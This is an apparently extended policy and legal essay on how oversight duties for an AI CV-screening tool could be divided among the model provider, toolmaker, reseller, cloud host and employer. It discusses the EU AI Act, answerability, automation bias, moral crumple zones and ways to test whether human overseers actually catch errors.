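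If the law made A responsible for such things, A might use its contracts to forbid all high-risk uses. B would then need another model. If several of the largest providers did the same, B might have to choose a free and open-source model, whose provider usually owes B no documentation, so E could end up with less information than before. A company that makes both the model and the hiring tool could keep selling its own product and would have fewer competitors.

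No one knows how many providers would withdraw, and they would also have reasons to stay. Some of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed worried that even raising ethical questions would drive customers away. A company with that worry would probably be reluctant to leave a whole market.

Supporters of a heavier duty can reply that it could cover only what A knows about its model or could find out with reasonable tests, so A would not have to foresee the conditions in every workplace. For example, A can measure how the model treats a gap in employment without visiting D's warehouse. A could also have expected its model to be used in recruitment, since the AI Act lists that use as high-risk. It could also have known about the risk of bias, because Gardhouse and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged applicants by gender and race.

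The law could also reduce the incentive to withdraw, for example by stating that a model provider that discloses known faults, announces updates and allows testing has met its oversight duty, even if D later assigns an untrained recruiter. Some restrictions would be welcome anyway. If A cannot say whether its model's reasons for a score are reliable, applicants may be better off if A does not offer the model for hiring.

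This reply works best when A runs the model on its own servers. If A publishes the model for anyone to download, A cannot see who uses it, update their copies or restore an earlier version. A can still test the model before release and publish the results, so a duty to disclose would make sense but a duty to monitor would not.

A duty on developers also leaves out firms that influence the system without developing it. For example, the cloud host's instruction to keep answers short could suppress the warning about unreadable CVs, even if A had documented its model properly and B had tested its tool carefully before the host made the change. Unless the law treats the host as a developer, the host would have no oversight duty even though it caused the problem.

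## The case for giving every actor a duty

Supporters of a wider approach would give a duty to the model provider A, the toolmaker B, the reseller C and the employer D, and also to firms such as the cloud host, which neither builds nor uses the hiring tool.

One argument for giving every actor a duty is that the stages of an AI system's life overlap. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes development, deployment and use as a joint process in which many actors have some influence but nobody has complete control or a complete overview. Suppose B retrains its tool every month on the shortlists that employers have approved. If the recruiter E approves a ranking of 400 applicants without reading it, B will train the next version on that ranking as if it were correct. E, who is meant to check the tool, is then also helping to train it without knowing.

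### What sharing a duty can mean

A legislature could split one duty between actors. To compare men's and women's scores, for example, B could supply the figures and D could read them. Neither part is useful alone, and if B sends no figures, D has an excuse for doing nothing.

The law could instead give each actor a separate duty, which it must meet whether or not the others meet theirs. B would have to build a stop function that works, D would have to appoint someone with the authority to use it, and C would have to pass on customers' complaints about it. If D never gave anyone that authority, it would be in breach even if B's stop function also failed. The AI Act already largely works this way for B and D, and supporters of the wider approach would extend it to the rest of the chain.

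Full answerability applies after something has gone wrong. Each firm that contributed to an unfair rejection would owe the applicant an explanation for the whole rejection, even if it was only one of five firms involved. This fits well with separate duties, because a firm that knew its task beforehand can later explain how it carried that task out.

### The argument that responsibility does not run out

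The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find it callous if the driver called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener concludes that the driver is morally answerable, meaning that the child's family can ask him to account for what he did and he has to reply.

To be answerable under Kiener's test, a person must have caused or contributed to the harm and must already have had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault. A driver who took proper care still owes an answer, though it can be short.

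Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the accident, so the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument.

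Several people usually contribute to a harm involving AI. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when the road looks clear, but its software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. Kiener replies that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing all of it. If two assassins each fire a bullet, and it takes both bullets to kill the victim, neither has caused a separate part of the death, and each has to answer for all of it. The size of a contribution can affect how strongly someone is obliged to answer and whom it makes sense to ask first, but not whether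 someone is answerable.

The idea that responsibility is not divided into shares comes from Michael Zimmerman, who distinguished being *fully* responsible from being *solely* responsible. A second wrongdoer does not excuse the first. Suppose an applicant misses an interview because A's model marks down parental leave and D gave E only 36 seconds to check each application. Correcting either failing would have got the applicant the interview. If both firms had an obligation to guard against unfair rejections, each is fully responsible for this one, and D's responsibility does not reduce A's.

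This does not make everyone in the chain answerable for everything. If an applicant is rejected because a faulty file converter dropped their CV before A's model could read it, the model played no part in the rejection, though it might have marked the applicant down too. On Kiener's account, A would not have to answer for that rejection.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that such people may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions. A, for example, could have tested how its model treats career gaps. Baum and colleagues conclude that a provider whose safeguards fail and a careful user of its AI agent can both be fully answerable for the same harm. Kiener co-wrote Baum and colleagues' paper and supplied this reply, so the two papers do not support each other independently.

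Baum and colleagues also argue that the people who can demand an answer are those whose interests the duty was meant to protect. An applicant could therefore question A without having a contract with it. A could justify its conduct or offer an excuse. It could also show that its model made no difference, or that its role did not require it to guard against this kind of harm.

### Does the moral claim support a legal duty?

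Kiener's argument only partly supports giving every actor a duty. Kiener is writing about morality, not law, and assumes that everyone involved in developing or using AI has an obligation to guard against its usual risks. The argument shows what follows if a cloud host has such an obligation, but not whether it should have one, which a legislature would have to decide.

A legal duty must also be more definite than a moral one. A host obliged only to "guard against unfair hiring" cannot know whether to announce a change a day or a month in advance, and it would be unfair to fine the host for guessing wrong.

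However, the argument does answer one objection to new duties, that D would owe less if A owed more. It also supports a fairly modest legal duty, the duty to explain. Under strict liability, a firm may have to pay even if it took every precaution, whereas evidence of proper care can be a complete answer under strict answerability. A law could require A, B and D each to explain its part in a rejection without requiring any of them to pay.

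Kiener argues that holding everyone answerable is not feasible, but that singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can volunteer to answer, which gives others permission to hold them to it. Firms with lawyers may rarely volunteer. A legislature could instead name D as the first contact and require it to forward questions to B, which would forward them to A. Choosing D would then be less arbitrary, because everyone would know the rule in advance. Whether anybody stays accountable in practice when many firms share a duty is a separate question.

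Compensation works differently from explanation. Suppose a court values an applicant's loss at €30,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could claim the whole sum from any liable firm. Custers and colleagues want each firm to pay in proportion to its control over what happened, which might mean €15,000 from A, €9,000 from B and €6,000 from D. This is fairer to D, but if B is bankrupt, the applicant loses €9,000. The applicant may also have to sue three firms instead of one, and Custers and colleagues accept that procedural law would have to deal with this. They would help applicants by reversing the burden of proof, so that every firm involved is liable unless it proves it had no control at all.

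### Three layers of oversight

Separate duties require separate tasks, and the framework by Gaube and colleagues is useful for identifying them. Its real-time layer deals with single outputs. Its systemic layer deals with patterns across many cases, which may require changing the task or the organisation as well as the system. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual obligations.

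Their main example is a tool for finding bleeding in head CT scans. It highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding.

| Layer | Radiology example | CV screening | Who could staff it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient | E checks a ranking before any rejection goes out | D |
| Systemic | A system designer watches for declining accuracy and retrains the tool | An analyst compares groups' scores, and an engineer repairs the tool | D for the comparison, B for the repair, with A's help if the fault is in the model |
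| Compliance | A hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | An officer judges whether a reported pattern is unfair and can stop the tool | D, or an outside auditor |

One person can work in more than one layer of oversight. A radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the people responsible for systemic oversight that the same error keeps appearing. In the example, the clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor.

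One organisation may not be able to staff every layer effectively, as the compliance officer's order to retrain the tool shows. A hospital can give orders to its own radiologists, but usually only the vendor can retrain the tool. The vendor can refuse unless a contract or a law obliges it to act. Similarly, D could stop using B's tool but could not make A repair the model.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form that organisations can fill in for each layer. When they tried it on a hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other, so the roles needed clearer definitions. They instruct users to concentrate on the layers their own organisation is responsible for. If five firms did this separately, they could all fill in the form well and still leave a task that no firm was responsible for.

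### A table for the hiring tool

Research is often vague about these tasks. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models, selected from 4,512 records. They report that researchers call for human oversight without stating who reviews an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. They also find that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

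This finding is about what researchers write, and firms' internal procedures may be more precise. The review is less reliable on the law, since it gives August 2026 as the date the AI Act's high-risk duties began to apply, although they were postponed.

A responsibility table can set out what each actor should do. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports on a discussion among people from industry, government and academia, held by AI Singapore with funding from Google.org. The report ends with a table of what developers, deployers, users, academics and regulators should do at each stage of a system's life. The table gives both developers and deployers the task of identifying gaps in responsibility between them, but it does not specify who watches a system in use or who may stop it.

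A more useful table would name who designs each oversight task, who performs it, who checks that it happened, and who must hear about problems. For the CV-screening tool, it could look like this:

| Task | Designs it | Performs it | Checks it | Must hear about problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review rankings before decisions take effect | B | E | E's manager at D | D's analyst |
| Compare groups' scores every week | B | D's analyst | D's compliance officer | E and B |
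| Suspend the tool | B | E or D's analyst | D's compliance officer | B, C and the authority |
| Investigate reports and repair the tool | B | B | D's compliance officer | C and all B's customers |
| Retest the tool after a model update | B | B | Outside auditor | D |
| Test the model for bias | A | A | Outside auditor | The host and B |
| Announce changes to standing instructions | Cloud host | Cloud host | B | A and B |
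| Collect complaints and look for patterns | C | C | B | B |

The tasks for A, the host and C go furthest beyond the AI Act. Many of the other rows make existing general duties more specific by assigning them to a named person.

The column for checking is easy to leave out. B could check the host by running the same 50 test CVs every night. If the answers suddenly became shorter, B would know something had changed even if the host had not announced it. E's manager could check E's work by looking at how long E spent on each application.

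The table also limits E's duty. E reviews individual rankings and may suspend the tool, but does not have to find a bias that appears only across hundreds of applicants. If a regulator later asks why nobody noticed that bias, D's analyst should answer.

Someone has to keep the table up to date. B could write the first version before selling the tool, and each firm could then add names and accept its own rows. If B changed hosts or D's analyst left and nobody updated the table, warnings would go to people who could no longer act on them.

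### Signalling a problem without having to solve it

Several of these tasks involve only passing on information. Custers and colleagues distinguish identifying a risk from responding to it. In their example, an engineer who notices an environmental risk in the production of a technology has to tell others so that they can respond, but does not have to find the solution.

This suits actors with some knowledge and little control. C cannot repair an override button, but it can tell B that ten customers have complained about it. The host may not know that B's tool warns recruiters about unreadable CVs, but it can announce that answers will become shorter. A may need months to retrain its model after discovering the parental-leave problem, but it could warn its direct customers the same day. B could then display a warning until the repair was ready.

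The duty would need a trigger, a recipient and a deadline to be enforceable. For example, the law could give C five working days to forward to B any complaint that a safety control does not work, along with the tool's version number. B would have to confirm receipt and report what it found within a month. If B had no duty to reply, the button could stay broken even if C forwarded every complaint correctly.

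A duty that depends on what a firm knows may encourage the firm not to find out. Custers and colleagues warn that people may avoid learning about a technology's risks so that they can later deny having had any control or influence. They recommend mandatory training, awareness campaigns and clear policies. Those measures seem too weak for a reseller that saves money by leaving complaints unread. A better duty would cover whatever the reseller would have known if it had read them.

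Custers and colleagues also propose extending responsibilities with fiduciary duties, the very high standard of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. These are much harder to define than the duty to signal, and harder to apply here because B's customers and the applicants can want different things. D may want a shortlist by Friday, while an applicant wants someone to read the whole CV. Custers and colleagues note that fiduciary duties come mainly from common law and may be difficult to introduce in civil law countries, which include most of the EU.

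### Feedback between provider and deployer

Warnings need to go in both directions. In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe, the hiring manager reports doubtful individual results to the technician and the compliance officers. The technician warns them both when the figures for a whole group look wrong, and the compliance officers report back if they find a serious fairness problem. The same arrangement could connect D and B.

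A feedback channel could also carry reports of problems too small to trigger D's existing duty to report incidents and risks. B could put a button next to each score that lets E report "work experience missing" or "wrong dates". One report from E would be weak evidence, but sixty reports from 40 employers, all about CVs with two columns, would show B that its file converter is failing. B could then repair it and warn the employers that had not noticed the problem. The button should send the type of error and not the CV, since B does not need the applicant's personal details to count errors.

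Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could give such channels some support. A manufacturer's failure to involve users in testing could, they suggest, count as an omission, and so could a user's failure to give feedback that a contract required. D would therefore have a reason to give E time to press the button, although a contract that demanded a fixed number of reports would probably produce many useless ones.

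### What cloud computing can teach

Cloud companies already publish tables of this kind under the name "shared responsibility model". The cloud company typically secures the buildings, the hardware and the network, and the customer decides who may log in and what data to store. The division of duties depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to update the operating system, while a customer that buys finished email software does not.

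According to Norhashim, participants in the Singapore roundtable suggested that AI could borrow from this model. In the hiring example, if B used the model over the internet, A would handle updates and keep records of the model's answers. If B downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, B would take over those tasks. D would be responsible for E's training and working time in both cases. The advantage is that each firm's duties depend on what it can change, even when its legal role stays the same.

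Despite its name, the cloud model mostly divides responsibility. It assigns each task to either the cloud company or the customer, and the cloud company usually decides which. This works reasonably well for tasks such as locking a server room. Responsibility for a low score is harder to assign, because the score may result from a combination of A's model, B's scoring method and an outdated job description at D. An AI version would need tasks that cover how these parts work together, such as retesting the whole tool after an update. It would also need a rule that no firm can refuse to explain its part on the grounds that another firm might be at fault.

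The roundtable also considered other comparisons, which lead to different results. If an AI developer is like a university, it is not responsible for what its graduates do. This comparison fits a model anyone can download better than one A runs on its own servers, since a university cannot quickly retrain all its graduates. If the developer is more like a component maker, it bears more responsibility, particularly when it made important design choices and only it knows about the flaws. A's hosted model seems closer to a component.

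### The cost to small firms

The most serious objection to giving every actor a duty is the time it would take. Suppose three people maintain the file converter in B's tool, and 500 other companies also use it. If each of those companies sent a two-hour questionnaire every year, the maintainers would spend 1,000 hours a year on forms, more than half of one person's working time. They might stop offering the converter to companies that make high-risk tools. B, which may also be small, would have to read notices from all its suppliers and answer its customers' reports.

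Custers and colleagues accept that wider responsibilities could discourage innovation and make companies reluctant to work together. They answer that better cooperation should mean fewer accidents, and that a firm with partial responsibility would have only partial liability, which could be less than it bears now. They give no figures for either effect and do not discuss small firms separately. A small firm would pay for the extra work immediately, while any savings from fewer accidents would come later and might go to someone else.

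It is better to make the duty fit the actor. Kiener thinks that everyone has the same general obligation to guard against harm, but that what it requires depends on a person's position and expertise. The makers of the file converter could meet their duty by publishing one notice that all 500 companies can read. They would not have to test B's tool or visit D's warehouse.

Clear tables might even save small firms some work. According to Norhashim, participants in the Singapore roundtable complained that unclear rules can lead deployers to demand more information than they need from developers. If B knew exactly what the file converter's makers had to report, it could drop most of its questionnaire.

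A legislature could also exempt small firms, but a firm's size is a poor guide to its influence on oversight. The three people who maintain the converter could scramble the dates on thousands of CVs with one bad update, and they may be the first to know. A legislature could reasonably excuse them from audits and regular reports but still require them to announce any fault they find.

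## Whether human overseers can do what the law assigns them

Dividing oversight by role, placing more of it on developers and giving every actor a duty all depend on the assumption that a recruiter like E, given enough information, time and authority, will notice when B's screening tool is wrong and correct it. Sceptics doubt this, and also argue that a law requiring human oversight can do harm because it makes a faulty system look safe and leaves the overseer to take the blame.

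### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted only fully automated decisions. Others stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is right.

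None of the strictest policies defined "meaningful", but Colorado's 2026 law does, and it requires the reviewer not to default to the system's output. Reviewers may find that hard to obey. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Green's second objection concerns what oversight rules allow organisations to do. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so. On this view, the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

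Vendors and agencies can also promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to human review when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff review. B could likewise advertise its tool as better at judging applicants than any recruiter, then answer complaints by pointing out that E approves every invitation.

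These examples show that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms, but not how many agencies would have dropped or improved an algorithm without an overseer to point to. The AI Act also gives B duties on data, accuracy and risk management, so E is not meant to be the only safeguard. Green's objection applies most strongly when B or D knows about a fault and leaves it for E to catch.

### Blame for the nearest person

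*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator overseeing a system can be blamed for an accident even if they had little control over the technology. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, and according to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine it alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber's software had misclassified Herzberg and had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver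 were possible.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a system can mislead the people meant to take over from it. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

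Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients reported pain. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation, so there was no early rush to blame the technicians.

A biased hiring tool resembles the Therac-25 in that the harm emerges slowly and E may see no sign of it. That is some reason to expect the blame to reach B. But E's approval is on record for every rejected applicant, so D can blame E.

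Elish examined a few famous accidents and how the American press covered them, but did not study how often operators take the blame or what courts decide. D or B would be responsible for any breach of the AI Act, but an employer can still punish its own staff. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

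### What studies of overseers have found

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An overseer may miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 percent of the time, although the information they needed was available. Green cites research in which London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

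People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful review, but these findings suggest it is a poor measure, because an overseer who often disagrees may be wrong to do so.

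Explaining algorithms' recommendations to people has not helped as much as hoped. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article gives no sample size or figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

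Overseers may also lose skill over time. The World Economic Forum article argues that people keep their expertise through practice, and that AI takes this practice away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing a missing clause. The article does not measure this decline in any group of overseers, but research on automation supports the general idea. Elish notes that the two junior pilots of Flight 447 had flown mostly in highly automated Airbus planes, and that some accounts blame this for their failure to recover from a simple stall.

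Human review has also worked. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This is good evidence because it comes from professionals doing their real jobs. Green contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse.

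In some experiments, people also made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. E could sort applications into "invite", "unsure" and "reject" before looking at the scores. This would take longer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people like a system less when it forces them to think for themselves first.

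Sterz and colleagues also describe a method in which the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people made more accurate choices when the system restricted them to the set. The method suits questions with a known right answer, such as what a photograph shows, but is harder to apply to hiring, where two good recruiters may disagree about the best applicant.

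These studies justify distrust of untested oversight, but not the conclusion that oversight never works. Green's review was also finished before language models became common in offices, and most of its evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions. The older experiments cannot show whether a tool that gives fluent reasons for each score would mislead recruiters more than a bare number does or help them find errors faster.

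### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight.

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive.
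- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

E can fail each of them. If D's system sends out rejections before it processes E's changes, E only appears to have causal power. A screen that hides what the tool extracted from the CV limits E's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list of abilities in Article 14 includes understanding a system's output but not its input. By the 300th application of the afternoon, E may be too tired to concentrate.

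An overseer can have the wrong intentions without bad will. Suppose E's manager judges E by how well new employees perform, and E suspects that the tool underrates women. The only remedy is to invite some women with lower scores. E should do this as an overseer, but as a recruiter E is supposed to invite the applicants who look strongest. Similarly, if E has to write a report after every override, E may approve a doubtful ranking to avoid having to justify a change.

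According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This helps identify a moral crumple zone. If E could not see the fault or could not act on it, E was not responsible for stopping it, whatever the job description said. If E had the information, the power and the time but did not bother to look, some blame is fair.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to time pressure, but say that considerable empirical research is needed to work out how some of them affect the four conditions. The conditions are useful for finding out why oversight failed in a particular case, but they do not predict how many errors E will catch.

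### Which firm controls the causes

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the Act places its duties on the firms that control the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to the design of the screen, the information on it, training, workload, task difficulty, accountability for results, and the user's state of mind and character. B controls only some of these. Laux and Ruschemeier compare providers with deployers, but the comparison should also include A, because a model that gives misleading reasons for its scores can lead E to trust a wrong score.

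| Cause | Who mainly controls it | Related duty in the AI Act | Does that duty name automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | B | Design for oversight | Yes |
| Instructions and warnings | B | Instructions for use; design for oversight | Yes, in the design duty |
| Reliability of the model's reasons | A | Documentation and written agreement only | No |
| Training | D, with material from B | Assign trained overseers | No |
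| Workload and time | D | Give overseers the necessary support | No |
| Incentives and accountability | D | None specific | No |
| Choice of overseer | D | Assign competent overseers | No |

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls at least as many of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product. They think the deployer's duty can plausibly be read in light of Article 14, so that the deployer would have to make its human overseers aware of the bias to the extent that it controls the causes, but no court has confirmed this reading.

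The word "aware" is also a problem, because B could try to comply with a pop-up telling E that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement. They argue that the measures should make automation bias less likely, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. But some of the best measures have little to do with awareness. If D halved E's workload, for example, E might make fewer mistakes without knowing any more about the bias.

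B might also make E trust the system too little. The Act warns against over-reliance but not under-reliance, so B would be safer if it filled the screen with warnings that made E distrust good scores as well as bad ones. D would then pay for a tool that E ignored, and some well-qualified applicants would lose their place on the shortlist.

A regulator that suspected automation bias at D would struggle to prove it from a single case. E might have approved a bad ranking out of bias, after honest reflection or by clicking the wrong button. Researchers establish such biases by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, but recreating E's work in one would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the times at which E approved each application. A log showing 400 approvals four seconds apart would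 be fairly convincing evidence.

Automation bias could also cause D problems under data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that lenders used when deciding on loans in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. If E follows the tool's ranking almost every time, D may therefore be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if B and D have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

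### The same figures, two verdicts

We can say that an overseer wrongly accepted a result only if we know what the right result was. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show how difficult this can be. Suppose B tells its customers that the tool treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest rate, and that it expects the tool to meet this threshold.

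Ten men and ten women apply to D. The tool recommends four of the men and three of the women for interview, so women are selected at 75 percent of the men's rate (0.30 / 0.40). This is below B's threshold and is a sign of unfairness by B's measure.

D can look at the same figures and disagree, because one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. D might also read the seven rejected women's applications and find that the strongest candidate among them lacks a licence the job requires. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a deployer may reasonably consider the number insufficient evidence.

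The number of applicants matters. With ten men and ten women, chance could easily produce a difference of one person. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the tool selected 400 of the men and 300 of the women, the ratio would still be 75 percent, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. D would then need a much better explanation than one missing licence.

E is not bound by B's threshold in any case. E's task is to protect applicants' fundamental rights, so the relevant standard is EU discrimination law, and courts applying it have relied less on statistics than on context and their own judgement. A court could find discrimination at a ratio of 85 percent, or find none at 75 percent. If E approved the list of four men and three women, it would therefore be unclear whether E had made a mistake, let alone whether automation bias had caused it.

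B and D could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on what should happen when the ratio is low. B's instructions could require D to hold the rejections if the ratio is below 80 percent, while a second person reads the applications near the cut-off. The instructions could also set a minimum number of applicants for the calculation and require D to combine small vacancies. B and D might still disagree about what is fair, but a regulator could at least find out whether D had made these checks.

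### Evidence before use

Since people so often fail as overseers, Green would make organisations prove that oversight works before they rely on it. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green suggests testing the oversight with laypeople first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

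The economist Johannes Walter made similar suggestions while the AI Act was still a draft. In ZEW's *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, Walter recommended that the Act state that oversight can fail, include tests of whether it works, and provide for feedback so that overseers can learn from past decisions. The Parliament Magazine article went further and proposed randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure a provider completes before selling a high-risk system. It argued that if the trials showed that overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form.

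The final Act requires effective oversight but does not expressly require a trial with real overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. D could tick both boxes and still give E 36 seconds per application. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers counted the faulty outputs the overseers caught and the good ones they wrongly changed.

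Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to design them, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a firm would have to repeat the test after every update or change of staff. They worry about small businesses in particular. But with vague standards, a firm has nothing to test against and can describe almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the answers are unclear.

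Testing would take much less time if B did it for all its customers. If each of B's 200 customers tested ten recruiters for a day, they would use 2,000 working days. B could instead test 60 recruiters for a day before selling the tool and share the results with every customer. That would be enough to find out whether recruiters understand the screen, but D would still need its own check to find out what happens when it gives a tired recruiter 400 applications.

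D could mix invented applications into E's normal work, some with errors planted in the score or the extracted data, and remove them before making any decisions. Ten planted errors would be too few, because if E caught eight, E's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. If E caught 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71 to 87 percent. A small employer would need months to collect that many cases, but B could combine anonymous results from all its customers and tell those customers which errors recruiters usually miss.

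Planted errors would also give E the feedback that Walter recommends, by showing afterwards which ones E had missed. The World Economic Forum article recommends that overseers also practise without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. E could rank one batch of applications a month unaided and compare the result with the tool's. The time this takes is a real drawback for D, which probably bought the tool to save time.

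### Checks on the overseers

Tests measure what overseers can do, but not whether they have reasons to do it badly. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, looks to democracy for a remedy. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, through measures such as elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI:

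- justification, including evidence that overseers are competent;
- periodical mandates, such as rotating outside auditors so that they do not depend on one client;
- collective decisions;
- limits on the power of any one oversight body;
- appeals and legal accountability;
- transparency about how people oversee the system and how well they do it.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years is less likely to become too friendly with B, but takes their knowledge of B's tool with them. Group decisions can cancel out individual errors, but members can also copy one another. Laux observes that combining two people's opinions almost never improves a judgement, so a rule meant to improve judgements this way should require at least three people. If three recruiters read all 400 applications, D would pay for three afternoons instead of one. D could limit the cost by using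 a panel only for applicants close to the cut-off.

Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions. A private employer does not answer to a parliament, but it could still publish its test results, let applicants appeal and bring in outside auditors.

Laux also raises the possibility of making individual overseers liable where existing law does not. Elish's findings weigh against this, because if E could be sued for a bad ranking, D and B would have even more reason to blame E. Green takes the better position that overseers should not be immune, but that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be allowed to blame the overseers. The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues could then limit E's responsibility to failures that E had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent.

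### A study that would compare the firms' measures

A legislature that knows who controls each cause still needs to know which causes matter most. If a better screen prevents most errors, the case is stronger for placing more of the duty on developers. If time matters more, the law should concentrate on employers. Researchers could test this by changing what A, B and D do, separately and in combination.

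Suppose 400 working recruiters each review 40 applications with a tool like B's. Researchers randomly assign them to eight groups of 50, one for each combination of three choices. A's contribution is represented by the model's reasons, which are either the real ones or merely plausible. B's is the screen, which shows either a bare score or the extracted data with warnings. D's is the time each recruiter has per application, either 36 seconds or three minutes. The effect of each choice can then be tested by comparing 200 recruiters with the other 200. The researchers plant errors in some applications and count both the errors recruiters miss and the correct scores they wrongly change.

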